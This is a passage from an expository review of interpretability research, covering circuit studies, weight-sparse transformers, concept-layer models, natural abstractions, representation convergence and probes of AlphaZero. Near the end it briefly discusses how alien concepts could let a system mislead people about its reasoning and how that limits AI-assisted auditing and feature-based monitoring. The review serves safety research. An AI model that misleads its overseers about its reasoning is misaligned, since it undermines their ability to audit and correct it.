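The difference between the families is much larger than any trend within them. Venkatesh attributes it to grouped-query attention. In Pythia, each head separately computes what to copy from each token, whereas in Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share this computation. The shared part is a bottleneck because damage to it affects the whole group. Most deployed frontier models use some form of sharing, so Venkatesh suggests that they may be easier to analyse than researchers commonly assume.

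The evidence for this explanation is thin. The two families also differ in training data, vocabulary and training method, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models trained with and without sharing could settle the matter. The factual task also used a different prompt format for each family. The paper is inconsistent about the number of heads for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, giving it as one in a table and eight in the text. The claim that factual recall collapses into a single bottleneck above a certain size rests partly on the figure of eight.

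A separate measurement supports some change with model size. Switching off every head in the first layer removed 36% of factual accuracy in the smallest Qwen model, but 97% and 93% in the two larger ones.

The Pythia results contain a small inverted U. For both names and shared facts, the middle model needs the fewest heads. This means little with only three models, because the middle one would come out best a third of the time if size made no difference. The pattern for shared facts also disappears when heads are measured as a share of each model's total (144, 384 and 1,024). That share falls with size, from 94% to 13% to 9%. The number of heads also fell with size, from 135 to 36 to 4, when Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it could recall instead of only the shared ones.

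### What a circuit reveals about a task

A compact circuit is useful only if it explains how the model does the task. Li and Subramani (2026) examined this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and general-knowledge questions. For each example, they identified the parts of the model that contributed most, and they defined a task's circuit as the parts that recurred in at least half of its examples. They then checked whether circuits were consistent (the same parts recur across examples of one task) and specific (removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does).

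The answer depended on the size of the parts. The table gives the results of one of their two methods for finding circuits.

| Parts | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers, so removing any one circuit did about the same damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP layers. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and these behaved much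 like neurons.

This casts doubt on what Venkatesh's bottlenecks mean. In the two larger Qwen models, both the name task and factual recall depended on a head in the first layer. Such a head may do something general, such as preparing every token for later processing, in which case finding it would explain little about either task. Venkatesh did check that removing a random head from a middle layer was harmless, but this doesn't show that the first-layer head is specific to one task.

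Results also vary with the search method. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits of heads and layers that overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the methods produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Differences this large between methods could easily hide a trend across models.

Their five models are too similar in size to test the effect of scale, but they also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. Reuse of parts across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of the run, as the model continued to learn. This is only modest evidence for decline, because the model performed at around chance level for most of training, and a circuit for a task that the model cannot do has no clear meaning.

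### Transformers with few connections

The models in those studies were trained in the ordinary way, but other researchers change the training to make models easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same training loss.

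One of the tasks is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. One unit in an early layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second unit from there to the end of the text.
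3. That value raises the score of the matching mark.

This kind of understanding can predict failures. In a harder task, the model must close a list of numbers differently depending on whether the list is inside another list. Its circuit detects nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore expected that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as unnested. It did, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

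Stronger versions of these models can be either easier or harder to understand. Removing more connections from a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. A graph of interpretability against strength would therefore slope down in the first experiment and up in the second, even though both use the same training data and method of measurement.

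The method is far from usable on frontier models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way, but hope to train one as capable as GPT-3.

Small circuits for chosen tasks also don't show how much of the whole model people can explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied this question one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, noted where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a simple rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring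 the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%. Rules that applied to more than half of the text did not count.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
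| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, and the comparison between the two models trained on stories is fairly clean. The test covers only weights in MLP layers, and a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Even so, about 85% of the best model's nonzero weights fail the test. Many of the failing weights have almost no effect on the model, but only about a quarter of the sparse models' high-impact weights pass.

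The forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues also describe their test of faithfulness as imperfect. The successful prediction about long lists is good evidence for that circuit, but a neat diagram for another task may deserve less trust.

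### Concepts built into the model

Interpretability rose most steadily in the models with a built-in concept layer that Madsen and colleagues trained at Guide Labs. With more training computation, these models improved on the three measures described earlier (detecting the concepts that the developers had labelled, keeping them separate from the rest, and sending predictions through the concept layer). They also improved on a fourth measure, how well the words that a concept promotes fit its label.

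Computation alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation among models. Model size and the quantity of training text, treated as separate variables, explained between 62% and 94%. Larger models were mainly better at detecting labelled concepts and keeping them separate, while more training text mainly improved the fit between concepts and their labels. So even in these results, interpretability is not a single quantity that rises with strength.

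In Steerling-8B, the company's largest model, 88% of a typical prediction comes from the concept layer. The layer contains about 33,000 labelled concepts and about three times as many that the model learns for itself and nobody has named. The 88% includes both kinds, so it doesn't measure how much of the prediction people understand.

The smallest models were also at a disadvantage because the concept layer held the same library at every model size. That layer made up about 89% of the parameters at the smallest size but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Some of the improvement with scale could come from the drop in this share.

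The measures also diverged during the training of Steerling-8B. The share of each prediction from the concept layer rose from 62% to 85% over the run, but in the final third the labelled and unlabelled concepts became much more entangled. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to training that hid too much of the text and gave the model less help from the correct concepts. They had not seen the entanglement in their smaller test models. Towards the end of the run, before they introduced further training to fix the problem, they tried to strengthen chosen concepts, but this had no effect on roughly a third of them at any setting.

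These results are not evidence for or against Olah's explanation that clear concepts appear, without any reward for readability, because they are the best way to do the task.

### Clear features without a full explanation

The comparison of French and English suggests that features may well become clearer as ordinary language models improve. But explaining the whole model also requires understanding the connections between features, which can stay obscure however clear the features are. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, interference weights, the accidental connections between overlapping features, would remain even with a perfect list of features. These weights can make two features look strongly connected even though they are never active together.

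This problem gets worse with scale because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of features. Two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million pairs between them. If one pair in a hundred has a sizeable accidental connection, a researcher faces a million misleading connections. With ten times as many features in each layer and the same rate, there would be a hundred million.

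Researchers can avoid much of this by explaining one input at a time, since most features are inactive on any given text. Gao and colleagues note that the best existing method for production models depends on doing this and still doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. They also mention a method based on sparse autoencoders, which produces circuits with thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. Both methods are of limited help to an auditor who wants to know what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs.

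The tools can also produce explanations that are clear but wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that researchers use to trace circuits through several layers. In a toy model whose workings were known in advance, transcoders could replace a chain of steps with a sum of direct connections. Suppose a model first computes whether A and B are both true and then whether C is true as well. An explanation in which A, B and C each connect directly to the answer would always give the right output but omit the intermediate step. If stronger models reason in longer chains, which seems likely, transcoders could omit more steps, and their explanations of stronger models could look simpler than their explanations of weaker ones.

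Gao and colleagues raise the more basic possibility that capable language models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, more accurate tools would show how complicated the models are without making them easier to understand.

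## Why a superhuman model's concepts might be alien

A language model can be hard to explain simply because its mechanisms are long, even if every part has a familiar meaning. Olah gave a different reason for expecting superhuman models to be hard to understand. He thought their concepts would be as crisp as those of near-human models, but that people would not have them. The argument for this has three premises:

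1. To do better than people at a task, a model has to draw distinctions that people do not draw.
2. Training rewards those distinctions because they improve performance, whether or not people can grasp them.
3. People cannot understand a model without grasping its concepts.

If all three are true, a model that outperforms people has concepts they lack, and people must learn those concepts to understand it. For interpretability to keep declining as models get stronger, the concepts must also get harder to learn, for instance because later ones build on earlier ones.

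To outperform experts, a model may need to draw distinctions that they don't. Suppose doctors see only whether a growth on a scan is smooth or ragged. Half are smooth, and 90% of those are harmless. Of the ragged ones, 70% are dangerous. A doctor does best by calling every smooth growth harmless and every ragged one dangerous, which is right 80% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7). A model that is right 90% of the time on the same scans must be telling apart growths that look alike to the doctor. Nothing in its training required the difference to be one a doctor could learn to see.

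### Three degrees of alienness

The trouble an unfamiliar concept causes depends on how hard it is to learn. Some unfamiliar concepts can be defined in existing terms. For example, a weather model might have a feature for warm evenings that follow wet mornings. English has no word for such evenings, but one sentence can explain them.

Other concepts can be learned only with effort. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) imagines a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics. Nobody there could follow a one-sentence explanation of a transistor, because it would rely on the concept of current, which relies on charge, and so on. They could learn these concepts in the right order, as students do today, but it would take years.

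Finally, some concepts may be impossible for a person to understand without help. A concept might depend on thousands of quantities and have no shorter summary, or it might require so many other concepts that nobody could learn them all in a lifetime.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the problem using two sets: the concepts that a machine understands, C_M, and those that a human interpreter understands, C_H. The difficulty lies in C_M \ C_H, the machine's concepts that the human lacks. They use the term "Alien Concepts" only for those that are effectively untranslatable into human terms. Olah uses "alien" more broadly, to include concepts that people could learn.

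Olah's reply about AlphaGo Zero in the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* is about concepts that people can learn but that "take more and more effort to understand". Dog breeders probably already had many of the concepts he learned from vision models, so his experience shows only that a researcher can learn an expert's concepts from a network. Concepts that no expert has may be much harder to learn.

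How alien a concept is also depends on who is learning it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the best explanation depends on the concepts an interpreter starts with. A feature that a mathematician could grasp in an afternoon might take someone else years, so the model strength at which networks start becoming harder to understand would differ from reader to reader.

### Outperforming people with familiar concepts

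The doctors in the example applied their two categories perfectly, which real doctors don't. If tiredness and haste lowered their score to 70%, a model could reach 80% just by applying the same two categories consistently. It would be superhuman while using only concepts that doctors already have.

Searching further has a similar effect. A chess program could judge positions only by adding up the values of each side's pieces. With about 30 legal moves per turn, it would have to check about 900 positions to look two turns ahead and about 729 million to look six turns ahead. With enough search, it might beat strong players without using any concept more advanced than piece value. People could understand its method completely and still be unable to predict its next move without repeating the search.

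Such a program is hard to follow because its calculations are long, and learning new concepts would not help. An auditor may only need to know what the program is searching for, which can be explained in a sentence, but someone who wants to know why it sacrificed a bishop may have to go through thousands of positions.

AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with search, so its strength alone doesn't show how unfamiliar the network's concepts are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between a model, the network itself, and a system, which may run the network many times or give it tools. They warn that explaining the network may not be enough to understand a system that does a lot of extra computation when in use. Some of a superhuman system's advantage may come from how it uses the network. New concepts are needed to explain only the part of the advantage that people couldn't match with more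 care, memory and time.

### Which concepts training favours

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts. First, there may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the one people use may reflect their needs and the structure of their brains. Second, some tasks may have more useful concepts than the human ones. Third, the true structure of the world may be very different from what people suppose, so a model's concepts would diverge from human ones as it became more accurate. The essay cites Olah's graph as the pattern that the last two reasons would produce.

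New concepts can also take more computation to use. Classical mechanics can predict the path of a cannonball, and quantum mechanics would take far more computation for no practical gain. A model with limited capacity might therefore keep the simpler concept. But the extra computation matters less as models grow, and a better concept sometimes lets a model solve a problem with much less computation.

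The essay argues that the outcome will vary by type of concept. It describes the final fall in interpretability as unlikely for everyday objects such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. It describes alien concepts as very likely in physics and mathematics, where human concepts have themselves changed much more. People today think about matter quite differently from the ancient Greeks, but about dogs in much the same way. The essay also predicts that advanced systems will invent special-purpose concepts for activities that people have never had to think about, much as the inventors of chess created the concept of a pawn.

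This division is sensible, but it follows partly from who sets the standard for a correct answer. People decide what counts as a dog, so a model that departs from their concept gets the answer wrong. How a protein folds doesn't depend on human opinion, so a model can use a strange concept to predict it without losing accuracy.

### Natural abstractions

The main theoretical case against alien concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. According to this hypothesis, the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different minds will arrive at them. Wentworth made the hypothesis part of a plan for understanding agency, which he discussed in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

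The air in a room shows why different systems might arrive at the same concepts. It contains an enormous number of molecules, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on a thermometer or a window. Any system that has to predict those effects has a good reason to use the same two quantities, whatever it is made of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who is very pessimistic about advanced AI, wrote in a 2022 list of dangers that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He applied this even to GPT-3, which was well below human level at most tasks. If he was right, models' concepts don't become familiar near human level, so models don't become easier to understand there, as the inverted-U hypothesis predicts they would.

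In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to whether natural abstraction works. If it basically does, he argues, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into a strong AI's concepts. If it fails badly, interpretability can offer at best weak rules of thumb that won't generalise well. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at perhaps 10–20%.

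Yudkowsky's reply below the post was more moderate. He wrote that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected an AI's concepts to differ more from ours when they concern possible actions, and most when they depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, people call something "easy to understand" when it takes them little effort. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no such concept, or might sort problems by which method solves them. He put human values and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, in this last group. If he is right, an auditor could understand a model's concepts of physics and still struggle to understand its goals.

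Another commenter objected that a mind with completely foreign concepts could not understand human textbooks either. It would have to rediscover science from scratch and would be poor at manipulating people. This is a good argument that language models' concepts would not be completely alien, because the models learn by predicting human writing and so need some way of getting from their own concepts to human words.

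But that only shows that a strong model can represent human concepts. Wentworth's hopeful case is also about translating human concepts into the machine's terms, whereas interpretability requires the reverse. A model could have every human concept (C_H) and still have a huge set of concepts that humans lack (C_M \ C_H, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notation). A chemistry professor has every concept that a ten-year-old has, but the child can't follow her work. Some natural abstractions may also be undiscovered, since temperature was presumably a natural abstraction before anyone had a clear idea of it. Natural abstraction would therefore make a model's concepts easier to find and perhaps to learn, but it wouldn't ensure that people already have them.

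### Whether strong models converge

If the world favours certain concepts, independently trained models should become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they scale, even if some learn from images and others from text.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested this by comparing vision and language models on sets of 1,024 images with captions. They found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly to each image, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match. The score expected by chance is about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

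On images with good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5, so vision and language models do resemble each other, but only partly. Most of this resemblance fits into about 100 dimensions, while the language models have 1,536 to 5,120.

The researchers then checked whether stronger language models are more like a vision model. Across 21 models, similarity to the vision model DINOv3 rose with scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions (r = 0.73), and on the general-knowledge test MMLU (r = 0.66). It was not significantly related to scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The MMLU correlation dropped to 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, and to 0.26 with short machine-written captions, where it was no longer significant.

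Herbst and colleagues suggest that science and general knowledge involve facts about the world that images also contain, while mathematical reasoning depends less on such facts. This matches *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, which considered alien concepts less likely for everyday objects than for mathematics. But it doesn't show that mathematical concepts diverge, because a caption about a teddy bear on a wooden floor provides little evidence of how a model represents a calculation.

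The meaning of these scores is also disputed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much similarity models of a given size would show by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger models score higher on several measures even without real agreement. When they corrected for this, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared, but the growth in shared neighbours remained. Models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are.

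Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the way the correction handles the choice of best-matching layers may have removed the overall trend. They consider it an open question whether representations converge as a whole. The main evidence is that representations share neighbours, which is one of the weaker forms of agreement.

Models can also be similar for reasons other than shared learned concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Randomly initialised models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so a high score can reflect a common design. Trained models were very similar in the layers before the point where a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly (0.875), and much less similar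 in the layers after it (0.274). Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in a problem in similar ways but do not share a way of solving it.

Mathematics was again an exception. On science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, models were more alike on problems that most of them failed, though the difference was negligible for everyday situations. On GSM8K, they were more alike on problems that most of them solved (0.89 against 0.76). Usama and Chang tentatively suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. If so, language models could converge with each other in mathematics even though their mathematical ability isn't clearly connected to how similar they are to vision models.

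### Convergence among models and human concepts

None of these studies compares a model with a person. If every strong Go program learned the same powerful concept that no human player has, the programs would have converged on a concept alien to people. The more useful a concept is for the task, the more likely programs are to converge on it. Evidence of convergence therefore fits both Wentworth's hope and a version of the final fall in interpretability in which all superhuman models share the same unfamiliar concepts.

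*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that better models should match brain activity more closely, but states that this depends on both the Platonic hypothesis and a separate assumption that brains share the models' representation. Models may also resemble each other for reasons that don't apply to people, such as similar architectures or overlapping training data.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that finding similar internal structures in different models is not enough to show what those structures represent, and raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose two models each have a feature that is active on every picture of a dog and on some pictures of foxes. The feature could stand for dogs, with some mistakes, or for a category that includes both animals. The models would match on either reading, so comparing them can't settle which is correct.

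Studies that compare models with people directly are more useful. Studdiford and colleagues found that stronger open language models tended to group everyday objects, such as lions and banjos, more as people do. But people already have concepts for these objects. The predicted fall in understandability for superhuman models concerns cases where people have no such concepts, and agreement about familiar objects is weak evidence about those cases.

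Convergence would still make the fall in interpretability less steep. If strong models share the same strange concepts, researchers could learn a concept from one model and recognise it in the next, rather than starting again with each model.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A model need not be strong to have alien concepts, although Olah's graph puts them to the right of human ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. Among the works they cite is a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues on patterns in images that help predict the right label but that people cannot see.

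A pattern too faint for people to see can still be informative. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose that in pictures of cats, half of these numbers are one step higher than usual and the other half one step lower, always in the same places. Nobody would notice such a small change. But a model can add up the first half and subtract the second, which raises the total by 150,528. If the numbers otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 50, the total has a standard deviation of 50 × √150,528, or about 19,400. The pattern therefore shifts the total by nearly eight standard deviations, enough to identify cats almost perfectly.

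Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, which makes broad patterns harder to detect this way and finely alternating ones easier. Real patterns are also unlikely to be so consistent. Even so, a network can combine a huge number of weak clues, most of which human vision discards.

This model is no more complicated than linear regression, and it might be unable to recognise anything except cats. Its concept is still crisp, because it tracks one category cleanly, but no person has that concept. Someone could define it with a list of 150,528 plus and minus signs and still couldn't see it in a picture.

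A concept's crispness is therefore independent of whether it is human, and Olah's graph describes at most a tendency for models to move from confused concepts to human ones and then to alien ones. Some units in the valley that seem confused may be responding to patterns like this. The patterns could also be accidents of a particular image dataset. If so, more varied training data might remove them, as Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis would suggest.

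### Understanding without grasping every concept

People can learn something from a superhuman system without understanding its concepts. In his review of Hubinger's post, Filan described how Go players had changed their opinions about which corner sequences favour which player by watching programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs. Researchers did not know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that people have worked out satisfactorily.

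An engineer might likewise notice that a certain feature becomes active before a model does something harmful, and block it without knowing what it represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a less precise explanation might be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but think guarantees about critical systems may need a highly precise one. The engineer's method relies on the cases observed so far, so if the feature stands for something people have never thought of, the engineer can't tell in which new situations it will matter.

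### Help from other AI systems

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suspected that the final fall in interpretability was "just an artifact of using a human overseer". He thought that with an "amplified overseer", roughly a person whose abilities AI systems extend, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high value.

The assistant might teach a person the model's concepts, finding a good order to introduce them and inventing examples. This would help most with concepts that people can learn with effort, and the person would end up understanding the model. Alternatively, the assistant might inspect the model by itself and report that the model is safe, without giving the person an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to those of an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons such as its track record.

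If interpretability means how well people understand a model, only teaching people the model's concepts improves it. A verdict on the model could still be valuable for safety. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that alien concepts will defeat methods that rely on people tracing a model's reasoning, but suggests that automated methods might still work.

The assistant also has to understand the concepts itself. An assistant much weaker than the model might not understand them, while an equally strong one would raise the same doubts as the model it inspects. According to the essay, unfamiliar concepts would make it easier for a system to mislead people about its reasoning. This risk applies as much to an assistant teaching people the concepts as to a model explaining itself. Hubinger's suggestion is reasonable when the gap between person and model is modest, but he gave no argument that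 it works when the gap is large.

### New words for machine concepts

A more direct response is to extend human language by coining new words for machine concepts. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed this in their 2025 paper *We can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite.

Science has often advanced by coining new terms, such as "entropy" and "gene", for things that people had no simple way to discuss. A word lets researchers collect examples of a concept, disagree about its boundaries and use it to define further concepts. A new word also removes the temptation to use the nearest familiar one, which could be badly misleading. If a feature responds to most insults but also to certain kinds of praise, calling it "insult" would lead an auditor to make wrong predictions.

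Naming a concept is easier than learning it. A word for warm evenings that follow wet mornings would save some time. Someone in the year 500 who was given a word for the transistor would still need a long course of study to understand it. If no unaided person could understand a concept, its name might not help them understand it at all, and having many such names could make people think they understood more than they did.

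### Explanatory optimism

The broadest reply to pessimism is a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It covers any intelligence whose implicit explanatory knowledge falls within "some explanatory complexity class". The strong form holds that people can understand everything that matters for how such an intelligence behaves, while the weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour.

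The strong form of the claim is that people could understand such an intelligence if they had enough time, good and concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. This resembles the physicist David Deutsch's view of explanation. Just as any universal computer can simulate any other, people might be able to understand anything that an intelligence of an equivalent class understands.

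Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they leave both its proof and its exact formulation to others. They argue that interpretability research needs to assume some version of it, because the research could not proceed if most of a model's concepts were beyond human understanding. This shows how much depends on the principle, but it is not evidence that the principle is true.

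The principle depends mostly on the term "explanatory complexity class", which is undefined. The principle might not apply to a superhuman model that belonged to a higher class than people do. If the class were defined as whatever people can understand, the principle would be true but uninformative. A useful version needs an independent test of which class a model belongs to, and nobody has supplied one.

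The analogy with computers also has a gap, because simulating a system does not require understanding it. One computer can simulate another by following its steps, given enough time and memory. A person with unlimited time could likewise do every calculation in a neural network by hand and get the right answer without knowing why it is right.

Even if the strong form is true, the curve can fall. Suppose a model has 100,000 concepts that people lack, and each takes ten hours to learn. Learning them all would take one person a million hours, or 500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A team of 500 people could cover them all in a year, but each member would know only 200. No single person would understand the whole model, even though every concept in it would be humanly understandable, as the principle requires.

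## What has been found inside systems that outperform people

Board-game programs offer the most direct test of the right-hand side of the curve. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, whereas an image classifier or a language model can pick up human concepts from its training data. Games also let researchers check whether an unfamiliar concept is useful, because a useful one should help a player find better moves.

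Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero combines a neural network with search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to explore possible sequences of moves.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the chess network. They expressed each concept as a formula that turns a position into a number. One formula gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and another compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move. Some formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote 116 more.

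For each concept they trained a linear probe, which tries to predict the formula's value c from the activations z of one layer:

c ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b.

They fitted the probe's weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They repeated this for every layer at different points in the network's training. If a probe does better on the trained network than on the bare position or an untrained network, training must have made the concept easier to extract.

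Probes could barely detect many concepts until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, their accuracy rose steeply across the first half of the network's layers and levelled off in the later ones. The researchers also tried to use human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material, the total value of the pieces, mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility gained importance mostly from 32,000 steps onwards. When the researchers used only piece counts, the weight on each piece type approached its conventional value after 128,000 steps.

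Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between successive versions before seeing the other results. He found that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of piece values and the version at 32,000 steps had a solid one. Later versions improved mainly in judging attacks on the king. His account matches the probe results well, and together they are strong evidence that a network can arrive at human concepts without human examples.

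A probe can extract a concept from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that concept. Stockfish's measure of imbalance, for example, was detectable in early layers but not in the last layer before the outputs, and it played almost no part in the network's estimate of who will win.

Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore split the activations into recurring patterns without a list of concepts, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. These layers may just be choosing a move, or they may be computing things the probes did not test for, which could well include any alien concepts.

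### The same probes on weaker and stronger versions

McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes throughout training, so they could compare weaker and stronger versions of one network by a single measure. Most probes' accuracy rose and then stayed high. But two of Stockfish's concepts, its scores for threats and for material, became easier to detect and then harder. The material score became less predictable from the later layers after 100,000 training steps.

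This is an inverted U in a system that ends up superhuman, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Stockfish's formulas are rules of thumb. A formula for threats might count every attacked piece, including pieces whose capture would leave the opponent much worse off. A weak network would not detect attacks at all. A stronger one would detect them and so agree with the formula. A very strong one would ignore the empty threats and agree with it less, but so would a human grandmaster. The decline would then mean that the network had moved away from a crude formula towards a concept that experts already have.

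The probes' largest errors show how a mismatch can arise without alien concepts. In all 12 of the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score most overestimated White's chances, Black's queen could be captured during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the errors come from a difference in how Stockfish and AlphaZero search. Stockfish extends its search until an exchange is over, so its formula doesn't need to account for what happens next. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

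It is also hard to say when in training the network reaches human level, because its strength in play depends on the search. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied AlphaZero in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and found that the search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them. A probe of the network could therefore miss a concept that already shapes the program's moves.

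Separate training runs also provide evidence on whether strong models converge. McGrath and colleagues reported in a 2021 preprint that concepts developed very similarly in two runs, but the resulting networks could still favor different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs ended with a probability of about 90% for one reply, and the other two ended with almost as high a probability for the other. Someone who studied only one of these networks might wrongly conclude that its preferred reply was better, when the preference was an accident of training.

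### Searching for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether researchers could learn something new from such a network. Several of them joined the later attempt described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). Schut and colleagues call the machine's knowledge M and human knowledge H, and look for concepts in M−H, which the machine has and people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write this set as C_M \ C_H. Schut and colleagues include new ways of combining familiar concepts in M−H, so an item in it need not be very alien.

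They first looked for signs that M−H contains anything. They fed 17,184 positions to the network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In one late layer, positions from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857 directions and positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269, about 5% more. The positions were not more varied in AlphaZero's games (728 directions against 730), so the difference seems to arise inside the network. But the comparison uses only positions from games, and a grandmaster may understand a kind of position well without ever playing into it.

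To find specific concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer, and that a plan based on the concept makes it more prominent than the rejected plans do. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line, they looked for the v that makes

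|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible while satisfying

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

For plans that succeed by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

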